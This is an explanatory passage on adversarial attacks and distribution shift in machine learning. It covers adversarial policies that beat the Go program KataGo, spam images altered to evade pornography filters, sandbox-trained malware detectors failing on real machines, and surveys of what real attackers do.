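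Rejectron limits the harm to other users because it rejects few of the inputs that the attacker left alone. A system that rejects whole test sets can be much easier to disrupt. Goel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that earlier TDS algorithms could reject a test set even when its distance from P was far smaller than ε, so an attacker who controlled less than 1% of the inputs might stop the service for everyone. Their algorithms and those of Chandrasekaran and colleagues are tolerant, meaning they must accept test sets within a certain distance of P.

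False rejections may fall unevenly across groups even when they are rare. A system that may reject 1% of P can reject everyone in a group that makes up 1% of P and still meet the guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that unequal rejection can itself be harmful. They advise against PQ learning for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs, where commercial systems have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because they were trained mostly on light-skinned ones. For such tasks they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

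## What does this look like outside the laboratory?

People who attack systems in real use often don't need invisible changes or gradients. Go programs stronger than any human have lost to opponents who led them into unusual positions. Spammers have used blur, rotation and stickers to get pornographic advertisements past commercial image filters.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training distribution P consists mostly of positions from its own games. An opponent with a different style can reach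 positions that are very rare under P, using only legal moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or compute gradients through it. When the opponent looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the opponent improved.

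The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a second opponent against the repaired version of KataGo, with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the whole group. The attack also worked against KataGo without the passing rule, as the table shows.

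| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but the last two figures are imprecise because, with only 50 games, two standard deviations are 11 to 13 percentage points.

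For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The opponent is weak at Go in general and loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on the Go server KGS. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

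Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary games had apparently not tested the positions where KataGo was vulnerable.

### Three attempts to repair it

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which the loop attack was under way. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after further training that increased its total computation by about half, the opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing a loop, but in a slightly different way.

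Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They expected Go to be a favourable case because the attacker has few legal moves to choose from and beginners can quickly learn to avoid the trap.

A newly trained opponent won 65% of games against the official KataGo network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits. Another opponent got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Another loop attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

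The second defence, an arms race of nine rounds, made some attacks much harder but did not stop them all. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent to beat the new KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each opponent it faced in training. But the last opponent, trained with 26% of the defended program's computation, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5% of that program's computation and never against the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

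The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large loops. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program lost 78% of games to an adapted loop attack at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

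The variations between these loop attacks make little difference to a human defender, but KataGo learned to handle the loops it had trained on and did not reliably handle new ones. As with spam filters, a fixed attack was much easier to defend against than an attacker who adapted. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

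The Go results are demonstrations by researchers and players, who didn't need to disguise their moves. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in self-driving cars or automated trading could have dire consequences, but they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Advertisements that evade image filters

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied images that real spammers had posted. Between March and August 2018, they collected about four million pictures from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese social media platforms that ban pornography. Their program looked for pictures with text or a QR code, located the people in them, and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then kept the pictures that at least one of four existing detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, had missed.

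This left 4,353 advertising images. The table shows the main ways spammers had altered them. The shares add up to more than 100% because spammers used several methods on many of the images.

| Alteration | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

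These changes are easy to see, but a spammer doesn't care whether the picture looks altered as long as viewers recognise the content and follow the link. All four detectors failed to catch the same 35.6% of the images, and the best detector caught 39.7%. These figures understate how well the detectors work on pornographic advertising in general, because the researchers had already removed every image that all four caught.

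In a separate test on 250 ordinary explicit pictures, Google's detector and an open-source one from Yahoo worked fairly well on pictures rotated by 90 or 180 degrees but missed many rotated by 45 degrees. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked pictures at such angles. If so, the spammers were exploiting a simple covariate shift.

The researchers also looked for high-quality images with nearly invisible changes that evaded all four detectors, and found none. To check that their program could have found such images, they made 200 by attacking Yahoo's detector with a method from Carlini and Wagner. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, but the researchers' program caught 196. A faulty search is therefore unlikely to explain why they found none, at least for attacks of that kind. The result might not hold for attacks designed to fool the researchers' program as well, or for other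 places and years. In a smaller search of 80,000 Twitter images, Yuan and colleagues found only six altered advertisements.

Spammers also reused images. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were variants of a single picture. One image appeared 4,171 times across 251 accounts. This reuse resembles the test-set attack, although the study does not show how the spammers chose their images.

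### Malware detectors on real machines

Developers of antivirus software often run known programs in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can record actions such as creating files or starting other programs. They then train a model on these recordings to tell malicious from harmless behaviour. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, Kaya (2023) tested how well such models work on customers' computers. The test used about a million recordings that an antivirus company had collected from Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018.

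With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless programs, one model detected 92.4% of malware in the sandbox and 3.8% on real machines. Using recordings from real machines to help choose the model's settings raised detection on real machines to 13.6%.

The programs themselves also differed between the sandbox and real machines. The company had recorded only programs that its earlier checks could not classify, so its data lacked easily recognised malware. The malware families that made up 90% of one sandbox's training set made up less than 20% of the malware on real machines.

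The same program can also behave differently in a sandbox than on a real machine. Kaya found that 6.5% of the test programs in one sandbox interacted with a particular Chinese web browser, and all of them were malicious. On real machines, only 0.2% did so, and none were malicious. A model could learn to treat this browser as a sign of malware, and the rule would seem excellent on any test set from that sandbox. Some malware also stays inactive when it recognises a sandbox. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, a later version of this work with revised figures, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this inactivity teaches models to associate very short recordings with malware, a pattern absent on real machines.

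The table shows the share of malware detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Training recordings | Tested on | Thesis | Later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 92.4% | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | 3.8–13.6% | about 17% |
| Sandbox, with remedies | Real machines | 19.6% | about 22% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 46% | about 49% |
| Real machines, with remedies | Real machines | – | about 52% |

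One remedy in the thesis was a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Kaya gave each malware family equal weight in training to stop common families from dominating, rather than minimising the loss on the worst family. This raised detection on real machines from 13.6% to 16.8%, but cut it in the sandbox from 80.3% to 27.2%. A second remedy penalised the model for representing the same program differently when run in two sandboxes, which raised detection on real machines to 19.6%.

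Even the improved detector would be hard to use by itself. The thesis's test set of real recordings contained 398 malicious programs and about 8,200 harmless ones. At these rates, the detector would flag about 78 malicious programs and 82 harmless ones.

Training on recordings from real machines helped much more, but analysts would have had to label up to 135 unclassified programs a day. The company could instead run each suspicious program in a sandbox before deciding. On a small sample with 48 malicious programs, the sandbox approach detected 43% of the malware, compared with 39% from the first recording on a real machine. But malware spreads while the company waits, and after a delay of more than 12 hours, the sandbox approach no longer prevented more infections. Kaya roughly estimates that one sandbox took 33 hours on average to process malware.

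Kaya and colleagues also let the detector abstain by rejecting recordings that differed from its training data, but this did not improve performance enough, and the detector rejected many harmless programs.

The test covered only programs that earlier checks had failed to classify, so these results do not mean that most malware escapes antivirus software. Kaya and colleagues estimate that this selection alone lowers a sandbox-trained model's detection rate from 95% to about 60%. The infections were real incidents, but the detection rates come from testing models on the recordings afterwards. Kaya calls the malware authors' advantage natural because they gained it without deliberately altering inputs to fool the model.

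### What is known about real attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues brought together researchers from universities and industry to compare academic attacks with actual practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real-world attacker who used gradients to create adversarial inputs.

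*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one independently. The paper argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

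*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used gradients to find which positions in an input to change and what values to put there, then tested many candidates and kept the best. The paper notes that an attacker could instead pick the candidates at random, without gradients. This was a research demonstration on a system in commercial use, not a criminal attack.

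Collections of "real-world" cases often mix incidents with demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. The 2018 phishing campaign that used invisible characters against Microsoft's email protection was an incident, while the altered encyclopedia pages in Google and Bing and the altered photographs that misled commercial image-reading assistants in 2026 were demonstrations.

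Phishing is a promising place to look for more incidents, because criminals have a clear motive and security companies already use machine learning against them. Some detectors compare a web page's appearance with that of well-known brands' pages. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) investigated how people respond to pages that evade such detectors. An evasive page must still convince visitors to be useful to a criminal, which limits how different it can look from the brand's real page.

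The public record probably misses many attacks. Successful attackers have little reason to explain their methods, and companies may not want to publish the failures of their own filters. The record may also miss some kinds of attack more than others, since people can notice a blurred or rotated advertisement that a filter let through, but not invisible changes to an image. A search like the one by Yuan and colleagues can partly correct for this.
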